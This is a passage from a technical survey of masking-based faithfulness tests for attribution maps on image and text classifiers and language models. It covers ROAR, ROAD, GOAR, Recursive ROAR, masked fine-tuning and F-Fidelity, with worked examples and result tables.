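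They smoothed each map in two ways. Max-pooling replaces each score with the highest score in the surrounding 3 by 3 square. Gaussian smoothing replaces it with a weighted average of nearby scores, using Gaussian weights with a standard deviation of one pixel. Neither filter uses the photograph, the model or the name of the attribution method.

With nine kinds of map, three datasets and three removal fractions, there were 81 comparisons for each filter:

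| Test | Max-pooling improved the score | Gaussian smoothing improved the score |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 |
| ROAD | 76 of 81 | 78 of 81 |

If smoothing made no difference, we would expect about 40 improvements in each cell. The comparisons aren't independent, because they share datasets and original networks, but the pattern is too consistent to be noise. The counts don't show the size of the improvements, which varied with the dataset, method and removal fraction. The effect was strongest on CUB-200, where the networks started from ImageNet weights instead of the random ones used in the original ROAR procedure.

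It makes sense that ROAD has the same bias, because filling in removed pixels from their neighbours restores more of the lost content when the map is scattered than when it is solid.

Song and colleagues measured blurriness by total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring values. In a mask of zeros and ones, this is the number of places where a removed pixel borders a remaining one. A hundred isolated pixels have 400 such borders, while a 10 by 10 block has 40. When they plotted ROAR's retrained accuracy against the total variation of the unsmoothed methods, a straight line explained between 83% and 96% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the dataset and removal fraction. This correlation alone doesn't show that smoothness caused the good scores, since smoother maps might also be more faithful. The filter experiment is better evidence because it changes the smoothness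 of a given map.

Grad-CAM was the exception, as neither filter clearly helped it. Its maps start as a coarse grid that the method enlarges to the size of the image, so they are already smooth and a filter a few pixels wide hardly changes them. This fits the explanation, because filtering should help less when a map has little fine detail.

### A better score and a better map

The data processing inequality doesn't show that every improvement from processing is spurious. Processing a map without access to the model can't add information about the model, but it can make the map more faithful. Suppose a programming error reverses a perfect map, so that the most important pixel comes last. Reversing it again restores the correct ranking. Squaring a signed gradient map is a more realistic example. It also needs no access to the model, and it may well put the pixels in a better order by moving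 strongly negative gradients to the top.

The 2023 version of the argument also has a gap. It extends the inequality from the maps to the masked images, but a mask records only which pixels are above a cut-off. Two models' maps may have the same top pixel and differ further down the ranking. Smoothing can bring those differences to the top, so the new masks distinguish the models when the old ones didn't. In the abstract of the 2026 version, Song and colleagues make the narrower claim that an improved ROAR ranking is not by itself evidence of more information about the model. The random rectangles support this without any theorem, because they contain no information about the model and still do much better than scattered pixels.

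A high-scoring map may still be faithful, since the classifier may really rely on a solid region and smoothing may remove noise. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) argues that smoothing does remove noise from gradient maps. It traces much of their fine speckle to max-pooling, in which a layer of a convolutional network keeps only the largest value in each small group. During backpropagation, the gradient reaches only the position of that value, which leaves a checkerboard pattern. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar pattern, so the speckle comes largely from the architecture rather than from what the network learned.

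Their method, FORGrad, removes fine detail beyond a cut-off chosen to maximise insertion minus deletion. On 1,280 other ImageNet photographs, it raised SmoothGrad's score from 0.23 to 0.37. VarGrad's score fell from 0.36 to 0.35, and SmoothGrad-Squared's stayed at 0.36. FORGrad uses the model to choose the cut-off, so the inequality doesn't strictly apply. But choosing one of a couple of hundred cut-offs adds fewer than 8 bits of information for a whole set of maps, so SmoothGrad's large gain must come mostly from the smoothing.

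Muzellec and colleagues also ran a check without masking, using the gradient to predict how small changes to an image would affect the output. The filtered gradient predicted these effects almost as well as the original. This suggests that the filter discards little useful information, but it doesn't show that the new pixel ranking is more faithful. Their μFidelity test removes random sets of pixels and compares the fall in output with the scores of those pixels. FORGrad hardly changed the results. They also found that random maps with more fine detail score higher on μFidelity, so the test has the opposite bias and can't show whether the filtered maps are more faithful either.

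Song and colleagues recommend reporting possible sources of bias, such as total variation, alongside the score, and not ranking attribution methods by ROAR alone. They don't want researchers to abandon ROAR or ROAD. Reporting these sources would help readers of papers such as *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, which supports its ROAD results with measures of how well its maps match the outlines of objects. A smooth map that covers the object could score well on both without reflecting what the model uses. Song and colleagues tested only images, and they warn that the bias may take another form in data without the same spatial structure.

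### SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad and a fairer control

The shape of their masks may partly explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did well in the original ROAR experiments. This is an inference, because Song and colleagues didn't repeat the ImageNet experiment. Both methods tend to remove whole objects, and Hooker and colleagues left the question of why this helps to future work. With half of each ImageNet photograph removed, SmoothGrad-Squared led scattered random pixels by about 28 points. On CUB-200, a random rectangle led scattered pixels by 43 points. The two leads aren't directly comparable because the datasets and training differed, but removing a solid block can produce a lead of this size even when the block is placed at random.

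Cai and colleagues instead suggest that the losing methods did worse because their rankings were signed. They argue that comparing signed and unsigned maps directly makes ROAR look better at distinguishing attribution methods than it is. Both explanations can be right. Squaring alone helped the basic methods only slightly, so the rest of the lead could come from smoother masks, more faithful maps or both.

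Scattered pixels are therefore too easy a control for a smooth map to beat and may be too hard for a speckled one. A tester could apply each photograph's mask to a different photograph, which keeps the typical size and shape of the holes but breaks their link to the picture. This control isn't perfectly neutral either, because masks that cover the middle of one photograph will often cover the main object in another.

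Another option is to make every method remove the same kind of region. *IROF* (2020) divides each image into segments that follow its contents, ranks the segments by the map's scores, and replaces them with the dataset's mean colour. The rationale is that an important feature of an image is usually a group of closely correlated pixels, so a single pixel's score means little. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) ranked and removed patches of breast MRI scans, using random order as the control. When they blocked attention to the removed patches, random order had a deletion score of 0.512. Grad-CAM and a method that combines gradients with attention weights both scored 0.336, so Grad-CAM's more diffuse maps gave it no advantage on deletion in this test. Using patches removes differences in fine detail, but a method can still improve its score by choosing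 adjacent patches.

### Removing a direction instead of pixels

*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, which shares an author with the smoothing study, abandons pixel-by-pixel removal. It first objects that ROAR's result depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose one class is centred on (1, 1) and the other on (−1, −1). Either coordinate alone separates the classes, so the tester has to remove both. If we rotate the axes so that one runs through both centres, removing that coordinate is enough, although the data haven't changed.

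The other objection is that ROAR removes pixels entirely, which ignores the size of their scores. Suppose two images from different classes differ by 1 in one pixel and by 2 in another, and either difference is enough to tell them apart. One map gives these pixels scores of 1 and 2, and another gives them 2 and 1. With either map, the images can be told apart until both pixels are removed, so ROAR can't distinguish between the maps.

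GOAR treats the whole map as a direction and moves the image the opposite way:

1. Subtract a multiple of the attribution map $v$ from the image $x$.
2. Add a little noise to the result and use a diffusion model to denoise it, which brings it closer to a realistic image.
3. Retrain the classifier on the altered data and find the examples it gets wrong.
4. Repeat with larger multiples and count every example that the classifier has misclassified at any step so far.

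The cumulative count is needed because moving an image too far can carry it past the other class, where the retrained network can distinguish the two again. The diffusion model is used to prevent leakage. Without it, all the attribution methods did worse than a random vector, and the retrained networks' gradients showed grid-like patterns, a sign that the networks had learned to recognise traces of the subtracted maps.

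In one experiment, the data had 64 features, each centred on 1 for one class and −1 for the other. The researchers mixed the correct direction with increasing amounts of noise. GOAR gave better scores to directions closer to the correct one, while ROAR and ROAD scored them all about the same. But every feature in this dataset is equally informative, so no ranking of the features is better than another, and ROAR's similar scores were correct. GOAR measured how close each direction was to the correct one, rather than how well it ranked the features. The paper accepts that removing pixels is reasonable if the aim is to rank individual pixels.

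They also used OpenXAI, a benchmark that takes the correct attributions from an interpretable model such as a logistic regression. The table shows how strongly each test's results correlated with the overlap between a map's top features and the correct ones.

| Data | GOAR | ROAR | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | 0.97 | −0.75 | −0.48 |
| HELOC (credit applications) | 0.95 | −0.63 | −0.52 |
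| Synthetic | 0.66 | −0.87 | −0.24 |

Across six measures of agreement on these datasets, GOAR had the highest correlation in 17 of 18 cases. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the correct attributions for a logistic regression are its weights, and the plain gradient ranks features by exactly those weights. On the other tabular and image datasets, GOAR consistently ranked the gradient and SmoothGrad first. A test that always favoured gradients would agree well with this benchmark whether or not it ranked methods correctly on deep networks. ROAR measures what happens when a feature is overwritten, which in a linear model depends on the feature's value as well as its weight.

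On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10, ROAR and ROAD hardly separated the methods and placed them below the random control, while GOAR separated them and placed them above it. But GOAR's control is weak. It subtracts a random vector, which looks like noise, and then applies a diffusion model trained to remove noise, so the image probably ends up almost intact. The paper also warns that the diffusion model may fail to remove smooth, unrealistic changes, so GOAR may have a blurriness bias too.

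GOAR needs a diffusion model for the data as well as retraining. Processing all of CIFAR-10 took 3 to 4 minutes on one graphics card. GOAR also needs attribution maps that work as directions, showing whether to brighten or darken each pixel. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, the two methods that did best under ROAR, give every pixel a score of zero or more, which indicates how much the pixel matters but not which way to change it, so GOAR can't test them fairly.

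## Masking words: from recursive retraining to large language models

In text, a masking test usually replaces the top-ranked tokens (words or parts of words) with a special mask token. This keeps the text the same length, so the model can't use a change in length as a clue. But people often express the same opinion more than once, so a faithful map can score poorly because the remaining tokens still convey the opinion.

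### A second clue in the same review

Madsen, Meade and colleagues use the example review "The movie is great. I really liked it.", which has ten tokens, counting the full stops. Suppose the classifier relies on "great" and ignores "liked". A faithful map ranks "great" first and need not rank "liked" above "movie". Under ordinary ROAR, the tester masks "great" at a removal fraction of 10%, and "great" and "movie" at 20%. A retrained classifier can still use "liked" to classify the review as positive, so its accuracy hardly falls and the faithful map looks no better than a random one.

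Recursive ROAR deals with this by computing new maps after every round of masking:

1. Train a classifier on the full texts and compute a map for each text.
2. Mask the top-ranked 10% of the tokens.
3. Train a new classifier on the masked texts and measure its performance.
4. Compute new maps with this classifier, mask another 10% of the tokens and retrain. The earlier masks stay in place.
5. Continue until every token is masked.

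In the example, the second classifier is trained without "great" and has to learn from "liked". A faithful map of this classifier ranks "liked" first, so the tester masks it in the second round, which leaves nothing in the review that reveals the opinion.

The rounds must run one after another, because the masks for 30% depend on the classifier trained at 20%. A tester with ten computers can train the classifiers for ten removal fractions at the same time with ordinary ROAR, but with Recursive ROAR the extra computers help only with other attribution methods or repeated runs. Recursive ROAR also requires the tester to compute maps for the whole dataset ten times instead of once.

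On the artificial dataset from the original ROAR paper, Madsen, Meade and colleagues used a linear model's weights as the attribution map. Recursive ROAR gave the same curve as removing the four informative features first, while ordinary ROAR did worse, so recursion found the redundant copies of the class information. But finding the class information in this dataset doesn't show which features the model uses.

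Madsen, Meade and colleagues also treat a poor result under ordinary ROAR as inconclusive, but under Recursive ROAR they take it to mean that the map is unfaithful. That conclusion is too strong, because redundancy isn't the only reason a faithful map can score poorly. In the earlier example with two features, removing the one that the deployed model used raised the retrained model's accuracy to 90%, while removing one of the two at random gives 85% on average. Recursion removes the other feature in the next round, but by then the faithful map has already done worse than random.

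Steps of 10% can also be too large for long texts. RoBERTa reads at most 512 tokens here, so the first step can mask about 51 tokens based on a single attribution map. On a dataset of hospital records labelled for diabetes, masking the 51 tokens ranked highest by integrated gradients left performance at 65%. When Madsen, Meade and colleagues masked one token at a time and retrained the model after each, performance fell to 55% after 10 tokens. The smaller steps removed more of the evidence with about a fifth of the masking, but they require retraining the model for every token.

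### The area between two curves

To compare results across datasets, Madsen, Meade and colleagues summarise each curve as a relative area between curves (RACU). Write $r_i$ for the removal fraction at step $i$, $p_i$ for performance when the tester follows the map, and $b_i$ for performance under random masking. With everything masked, performance is $b_I$. Then

$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\sum_i \frac{1}{2}(r_{i+1}-r_i)\big[(b_i-p_i)+(b_{i+1}-p_{i+1})\big]}{\sum_i \frac{1}{2}(r_{i+1}-r_i)\big[(b_i-b_I)+(b_{i+1}-b_I)\big]}$$

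The numerator is the area between the random curve and the map's curve, and the denominator is the area between the random curve and the fully masked result. A positive score means the map did better than random masking overall, and a negative score means it did worse.

Suppose random masking gives performance of 90%, 70% and 50% at removal fractions of 0%, 50% and 100%, and the map gives 90%, 55% and 50%. The area between the two curves is 7.5 points and the area between the random curve and the 50% floor is 20, so RACU is 37.5%. The area between curves is only approximately independent of the step size, although the paper describes it as independent. A map that brought performance down to 50% at the first step would have a RACU of 50% with these two steps, but 90% with ten steps and the same straight random curve.

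Dividing by the second area matters because models can still score well on some datasets when every maskable token is masked. In SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The test masks only one of the two sentences, and RoBERTa still scores 71% from the other, compared with 91% on the full text. A high RACU on SNLI can therefore come from a difference of only a few points.

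Madsen, Meade and colleagues ran their tests on eight datasets with two models, RoBERTa and a small recurrent network that reads a text token by token and combines the results using attention weights. The table gives RACU in percent for three of the datasets. IMDB contains film reviews, and bAbI-3 contains artificial stories with questions that require three facts from the story. RoBERTa has no scores for attention because there is no agreed way to turn its many attention layers into one map.

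| Attribution method | IMDB, recurrent | IMDB, RoBERTa | SNLI, recurrent | SNLI, RoBERTa | bAbI-3, recurrent | bAbI-3, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 29.8 | – | 36.5 | – | 77.7 | – |
| Gradient | 3.1 | 25.4 | 18.7 | 50.7 | 73.0 | 34.0 |
| Gradient times input | 28.4 | 16.9 | −10.7 | 41.0 | 53.9 | 22.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 32.5 | 35.1 | −13.9 | 56.7 | 25.9 | −27.9 |

Integrated gradients is the best method for RoBERTa on SNLI but the worst for the recurrent network on the same data. For RoBERTa on bAbI-3, it is worse than random. A ranking from one model or task is therefore a poor guide to the ranking for another. The exact bAbI-3 figures for RoBERTa are uncertain because the model's performance varied widely over the five runs, but the difference between the two models on SNLI is far larger than the reported uncertainty.

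Attention did well on most datasets, although several earlier studies had judged it unfaithful. Some of them did so because attention disagreed with gradients, which is weak evidence when the gradient maps may be wrong too. For both models, the gradient beat random masking on the diabetes records only with the recursive test. Recomputing the maps should help most on long, repetitive records like these.

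### When a surviving word gives away the label

Madsen, Meade and colleagues compute each map for the correct label instead of the predicted label. They do this because masking the words behind a wrong prediction could improve performance, which would count against a faithful map. But a map computed for the correct label depends on that label, so the masks can reveal it.

Suppose a map ranks "bad" highly in negative reviews but not in positive ones, where it appears in phrases such as "not bad". The tester then masks the word only in negative reviews. Any review that still shows "bad" must be positive, and a retrained classifier can learn this rule.

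Masking can raise accuracy. Suppose "bad" appears in 60 of 100 negative reviews and 40 of 100 positive ones. A classifier that uses only this word predicts "negative" when it appears and "positive" otherwise, and is right 60% of the time. After the tester masks the word in the negative reviews, a new classifier predicts "positive" for the 40 reviews that still contain it and "negative" for the rest. It gets those 40 and all 100 negative reviews right, so its accuracy is 70%.

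In images, leakage comes from the shape or position of the masked region. Here the clue is a word that the tester left visible, so disguising the masks wouldn't remove it. Explaining the predicted label instead of the true one wouldn't help much either if the classifier is accurate, because the two are then usually the same.

Recursion can remove some of this leakage. In the next round, "bad" is strong evidence for a positive review, so a faithful map ranks it highly and the tester masks it in those reviews too. But other words masked in that round may create new leaks. With RoBERTa on bAbI-3, performance rose slightly at around 60% masking, which a loss of information can't explain. Madsen, Meade and colleagues argue that leakage can make a map look less faithful than it is, but not more faithful. This is reasonable, since a leaked label helps the classifier and lower performance in this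 test indicates a more faithful map.

### Making masks part of the original training

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, proposed training the classifier to handle masked text from the start, so that it doesn't have to be retrained for each test. To show why this is needed, they describe a classifier that has learned to label single words as positive or negative. Masking the word always leaves the same input, a single mask token, which the classifier never saw while learning the task. Its output for that token therefore depends on arbitrary factors such as the random starting weights.

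Suppose the classifier gives "great" a positive probability of 0.95. If one training run gives the mask token 0.9, masking "great" lowers the output by 0.05. If another run gives the mask token 0.2, masking "great" lowers it by 0.75. The word then looks much more important in the second classifier than in the first, even though both may have learned exactly the same thing about it.

Hase and colleagues added a second copy of each text to every training batch, keeping only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. This lowered accuracy on full texts by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, and raised accuracy on texts with tokens removed by up to 22.9 points. Before this training, accuracy depended heavily on how they removed the tokens. Blocking attention to them or using a mask token worked best, while averaging over words that could plausibly fill the gap was often more than 10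 points worse. After the training, the removal methods they compared gave almost the same results, much as Covert and colleagues later found with image patches.

The training also changed the explanations' scores. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about short passages, LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 52.0 to 36.3 points. Hase and colleagues take such differences as a sign that unfamiliar inputs had inflated the original scores. But part of the fall may reflect a real change in the model, because a model trained on text with missing words may learn to use several clues, so that removing the most important ones does less damage.

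Madsen, Reddy and Chandar built on this idea in their work on RoBERTa, a masked language model that learns by predicting hidden words. Its training inputs therefore already include the mask token. But training such models usually masks only about 12% to 15% of the tokens, while a masking test masks up to 100%. Fine-tuning a model for another task may also reduce its ability to handle the mask token.

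They leave half of each training batch intact. For each text in the other half, they draw a masking rate uniformly between 0% and 100% and mask that share of its tokens at random. The intact half maintains ordinary performance. When they masked every text instead, performance fell and training often became unstable.

The tester then masks the top-ranked tokens, computes a new map with the same model and masks more. This is the recursive test without retraining, so the tested model is the one people will use. Only the test texts need maps. The model also can't learn the "bad" rule, because it trained on random masks unrelated to the label.

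### Checking that masked text is familiar

When every token is masked, a text classifier should do at least as well as always guessing the most common class. RoBERTa with ordinary fine-tuning did worse, so the fully masked text was misleading it. With masked fine-tuning, it performed about as well as the constant guess.

Nobody knows how well a model should perform on partly masked text. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar therefore use a statistical test called MaSF. They run randomly masked validation texts through the model and record how each value in its hidden layers is distributed. For each masked test text, they calculate how unusual its hidden values are compared with those distributions and combine the results into a p-value. They combine the p-values of all the texts into one for the whole dataset, and if that p-value is below 0.05, they count the masked data as out-of-distribution.

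Madsen, Reddy and Chandar repeat this check for every attribution method and removal fraction, because an attribution map may produce masks that random masking rarely does. With masked fine-tuning, the masked data passed consistently, except on a few datasets at 100% masking. They attribute those failures to a weakness of MaSF, since few validation texts have masking rates near 100%. With ordinary fine-tuning, the masked data often failed.

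Passing the test doesn't prove that the masked texts are familiar, because a statistical test can miss a real difference, as the researchers acknowledge. MaSF also doesn't measure whether the model's answers make sense, so the researchers combine it with the performance checks.

### Results and costs on 16 datasets

Masked fine-tuning didn't reduce performance on intact text for any of the 16 datasets. The table compares RACU scores, in percent, for RoBERTa on bAbI-2 and on SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews. Signed maps rank words that support the prediction above words that count against it, while unsigned maps rank words only by the size of their scores. Leave-one-out applies occlusion to one token at a time. Beam search looks for the masking order that lowers the output most.

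| Attribution method | SST2, masked fine-tuning | SST2, Recursive ROAR | bAbI-2, masked fine-tuning | bAbI-2, Recursive ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 40.4 | 26.1 | 96.3 | 57.8 |
| Gradient times input, unsigned | 23.5 | 18.6 | 92.0 | 48.1 |
| Integrated gradients, unsigned | 45.3 | 32.9 | 98.3 | 42.0 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 105.6 | – | 136.3 | – |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 171.3 | – | 136.0 | – |
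| Beam search | 187.3 | – | 139.2 | – |

Scores can exceed 100% because performance can fall below the fully masked level. If the tester masks every word that makes a review positive and leaves "slow" and "predictable", the model wrongly predicts "negative", whereas with every word masked it would be right about half the time. Retraining would reduce this effect because a new model could learn that such leftover words now indicate a positive review.

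Leave-one-out and beam search did best, and the researchers point out that both benefit from a model that handles masks well. Like occlusion and RISE on images, they may also have an advantage because the test uses masking. Beam search also optimises the test result directly.

The higher scores for gradients and integrated gradients are encouraging, but they don't show that these methods were underrated before. Masked fine-tuning produces a different RoBERTa, whose gradients may be more informative because the model is more robust. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar suggest both this explanation and the absence of leakage. They couldn't separate the two effects by testing an ordinary RoBERTa, because masked inputs would be out-of-distribution for it.

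The drawback is that developers must choose this training before they deploy the model. It can't help with an existing classifier, and a newly tuned copy may rely on different words. Training also took more passes through the data, sometimes about twice as many. On bAbI-2 and bAbI-3, up to three of the five runs with the larger RoBERTa were unstable, though better settings might prevent this. F-Fidelity, another test, also uses a single round of fine-tuning with random masks.

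### Large language models and their replacement tokens

Decoder-only language models, such as Llama and Mistral, generate text by predicting each token from the ones before it. They usually aren't trained with a mask token, so masked fine-tuning would have to teach them one. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar think this is possible but expect it to be harder than with RoBERTa. Retraining a large model for every removal fraction is rarely practical, and outsiders can't do it if the developer provides only the model's outputs. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports that ROAR ranked the methods in the same order as its other tests did, but doesn't print the figures.

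Most researchers therefore leave the model unchanged and alter the prompt, but they haven't settled on what should replace the masked words. *DMDIntel* (2026) uses whitespace, while *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) overwrites whole sentences with end-of-sequence tokens. A model may have learned that an end-of-sequence token means the text is over, so this replacement may not be neutral. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) points out that deleting tokens can also make a prompt unlike the training data.

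Sridhar and colleagues replaced words in medical exam questions with a made-up placeholder and used MCal to correct the answers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. MCal fits $m^2 + m$ parameters for $m$ possible answers, which is 20 for a question with four answers but about 10 billion for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The full version therefore suits multiple-choice questions much better than open-ended writing. They suggest a version with far fewer parameters when there are many classes.

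### Masking part of a word's vector

Language models turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, mask part of this vector instead of the whole word. If a word's score is 0.8, their sufficiency test keeps each number in its vector with 80% probability and sets the others to zero. Their comprehensiveness test keeps each number with 20% probability. The result depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order, and the tester doesn't have to choose what fraction of words to remove.

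The tests were judged by how often a real attribution map scored better than a random map for the same text. The experiments used classifiers from the BERT family, which includes RoBERTa, and four datasets.

| Test | Masking whole words | Masking parts of vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.394 | 0.529 |
| Sufficiency | 0.349 | 0.462 |

Partial masking did better on average, but these results are weak. A test that couldn't distinguish real maps from random ones would give values of about 0.5 if there were no ties. Ties count against the real map, and they are more likely because the formulas ignore any rise in the output, so a value below 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean that random maps scored better more often than real ones. Still, a sufficiency test in which the real map scores better in 46% of comparisons is hard to rely on.

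Partial masking assumes that a damaged vector acts like a weaker version of the word. The model wasn't trained on such vectors, so half the numbers in the vector for "great" may not represent "fairly good" or anything else. Zhao and Aletras argue that partial masking is less disruptive than removing whole words, but they compare the test scores and don't directly measure how unusual the inputs are.

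### Keeping the same number of words

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in a version of this test for decoder-only models. That version randomly keeps or zeroes each token's whole vector, keeping it with a probability equal to the token's attribution score. The expected number of tokens kept is the sum of the scores, so a method that gives every token a high score keeps more of the text.

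On IMDB reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the expected number of words ranged from 8 for a method called Value Zeroing to 80 for a map of random scores. The random map had a sufficiency score of 0.132, where higher is better, and beat attention, integrated gradients and four other real methods, which scored between 0.032 and 0.089. The random map did well because it kept about half of each review.

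To correct this, Huang and Chan choose a target share $\pi$ of words to keep and raise all the scores in a text to the same power $\alpha$, so that their average equals the target:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of word $i$, between 0 and 1, and $m$ is the number of words. Suppose one map gives three words the scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01. The maps rank the words in the same order, but the first keeps 1.5 words on average and the second only 1.07. With a target of 0.5, the first map needs no change, and the second map's scores are raised to the power 1/2. This makes them equal to the first map's scores, so the two maps get the same result.

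They measure how much the masking changes the model's prediction of the next token with the Hellinger distance. For probabilities $p_j$ before masking and $q_j$ after, it is

$$H = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_j \left(\sqrt{p_j}-\sqrt{q_j}\right)^2}$$

The distance is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with no overlap. Write $H_0$ for the distance when all the vectors are zero, $H_{\text{keep}}$ when the test tends to keep high-scoring words, and $H_{\text{remove}}$ when it tends to remove them. The two scores, for both of which higher is better, are

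$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{\max(0,\, H_0 - H_{\text{keep}})}{H_0} \qquad\qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{H_{\text{remove}}}{H_0}$$

Huang and Chan calculate them at 19 targets from 0.05 to 0.95, average 15 random samples at each target, and take the area under the curve. Each score requires 285 masked runs for every map and predicted token, but no training. They test Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three classification datasets and two open-ended generation datasets, repeating the measurement at every fifth generated token for the latter.

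Their own attribution method, Grad-ELLM, combines gradients with attention. It had the highest average comprehensiveness on both models, while no method clearly led on sufficiency. But its lead on one model depends on a single dataset, BoolQ. Grad-ELLM averaged 0.919 on that model, against 0.887 for the runner-up, but it scored 2.398 on BoolQ and below 0.8 on each of the other four datasets. Without BoolQ it falls to fourth place. On the other model, it led by only 0.003. They also used these same scores to choose how many of the network's layers Grad-ELLM should use for each dataset, which gives it a further advantage.

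A comprehensiveness score above 1 means that removing some of the words changed the prediction more than removing all of them did. Such a score is hard to interpret as a share of the lost information. The partly zeroed prompt may itself disrupt the model and cause some of the change.

With Llama-3.1-70B, Grad-ELLM again had the best comprehensiveness, at 0.420, just ahead of attention at 0.416. Random scores reached 0.377, beating integrated gradients and two other gradient-based methods. On SST2 with the smaller Llama, most methods beat random scores on sufficiency only when the test kept at least half of the words. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the model needs that much context to do the task or the maps rank their top words badly.

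Their correction equalizes the expected number of words kept, but not the information in those words, so keeping "the" counts the same as keeping "great". The power transformation also can't raise a score of exactly zero, so if 40% of the words score zero, the test can't keep more than 60% of the text unless the tester first adjusts the scores. Huang and Chan also acknowledge that a prompt with zeroed vectors may still differ from natural text.

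### Rewriting the important words

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, use a second language model to replace tokens with new ones instead of blanks. They train this editor on texts with 5% to 50% of the tokens hidden, together with the correct label, and it learns to fill the gaps with tokens that fit the label.

The test hides the top-ranked 10% of the tokens, and the editor fills them in to suit the classifier's second-choice label. If the prediction doesn't change, the test hides 20%, then 30%, and so on up to 50%. A faithful map should rank the most important words highest, so the editor should need to replace fewer words to change the prediction.

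They used two versions of the language model Gemma-2b as classifiers, one they fine-tuned for each dataset and one trained to follow instructions in general. To measure how strange the altered texts were, they calculated each one's probability according to the classifier. They counted a text as out-of-distribution if it was less probable than 99% of the original texts. The table gives the share of altered SST-2 texts that counted as out-of-distribution, as a range across three attribution methods.

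| Replacement | Fine-tuned Gemma (%) | Instruction-following Gemma (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mask token | 0.0–0.5 | 93.3–98.5 |
| Token for unknown words | 0.6–1.8 | 97.3–99.8 |
| Blocking attention | 0.0–0.1 | 62.6–80.9 |
| Deleting the tokens | 0.3–2.3 | 19.9–81.4 |
| Editor based on Pythia-1.4B | 0.7–1.3 | 1.4–1.7 |
| Editor based on GPT-J-6B | 0.7–2.0 | 6.4–10.9 |

For the instruction-following model, rewriting produced far more natural texts than any kind of removal. Deletion made 19.9% of the texts unusual when the tester followed gradient maps but 81.4% with KernelSHAP, so a comparison based on deletion could confuse the quality of a map with the oddness of the remaining text. The low figures for the fine-tuned model are harder to interpret because fine-tuning can make a model less sensitive to unnatural language. The altered texts may be just as strange without the measure detecting it.

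On SST-2 with the Pythia-1.4B editor, changing the fine-tuned model's prediction required editing an average of 33.5% of the tokens when a gradient method ranked them, 44.6% with random rankings and 45.7% with integrated gradients. The gradient method's advantage over random rankings was 11.1 percentage points for this model but 3.4 for the instruction-following model. On AG-News, which sorts news articles into four topics, no method consistently beat random rankings for the instruction-following model. These averages understate some differences because a text whose label never changes counts as 50%, no matter how far the editor was from changing it.

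Integrated gradients did better in Huang and Chan's test, where it beat random scores on average sufficiency with both of their smaller models. The two studies used different language models and different settings for integrated gradients, so the disagreement doesn't show which test is right. The three editors' rankings agreed well with each other, but the editors were trained on the same task in much the same way and could share a bias.

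Rewriting assumes that if the prediction changes, the words the editor replaced were important. But the replacements also add new evidence. In "The movie is great. I really liked it.", the editor could replace "great" and "liked" to get "The movie is awful. I really hated it." It could also keep both words and replace "The", "movie" and "really" to get "Nothing here is great. I never liked it." A map that ranked those three words first would need only one more replacement than a map that ranked "great" and "liked" first, even if those three had no effect on the classifier's prediction for the original review. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also warn that an editor may learn to exploit a classifier's shortcuts, and they tested the method only on classification.

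## F-Fidelity: fine-tuning once on random masks

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar trained a language model on randomly masked text so that they could test it without retraining. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a copy of an existing model in the same way, for images and time series as well as text. The original model produces the attribution maps, and the copy is used to test them. Because the training masks are random, one copy can test every attribution method and removal fraction, and it can't learn to infer the class from the shape of a method's masks. The test removes only small random samples of the ranked features, so the copy never loses a larger share of the input than it did in training.

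### Plain and robust fidelity

The test builds on two scores that are common in research on graph neural networks, which process linked items such as the atoms in a molecule. Let $r_i$ be the explanation of input $x_i$, meaning its $s$ top-ranked features, and let $y_i$ be the correct class. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. For $n$ test inputs, plain fidelity is

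$$\text{Fid}^+ = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big(f(x_i)=y_i\big)-\mathbb{1}\big(f(x_i\setminus r_i)=y_i\big)\Big]$$

$$\text{Fid}^- = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big(f(x_i)=y_i\big)-\mathbb{1}\big(f(r_i)=y_i\big)\Big]$$

$\text{Fid}^+$ is the fall in accuracy when the tester masks the explanation, so higher is better. $\text{Fid}^-$ is the fall when the tester keeps only the explanation, so lower is better. They are versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency that use accuracy instead of the class probability.

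Both scores can require very unusual inputs. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network that predicts whether a molecule causes mutations. The accepted explanation is a nitro group with only two bonds, and a graph that small is very different from the whole molecules in the training data.

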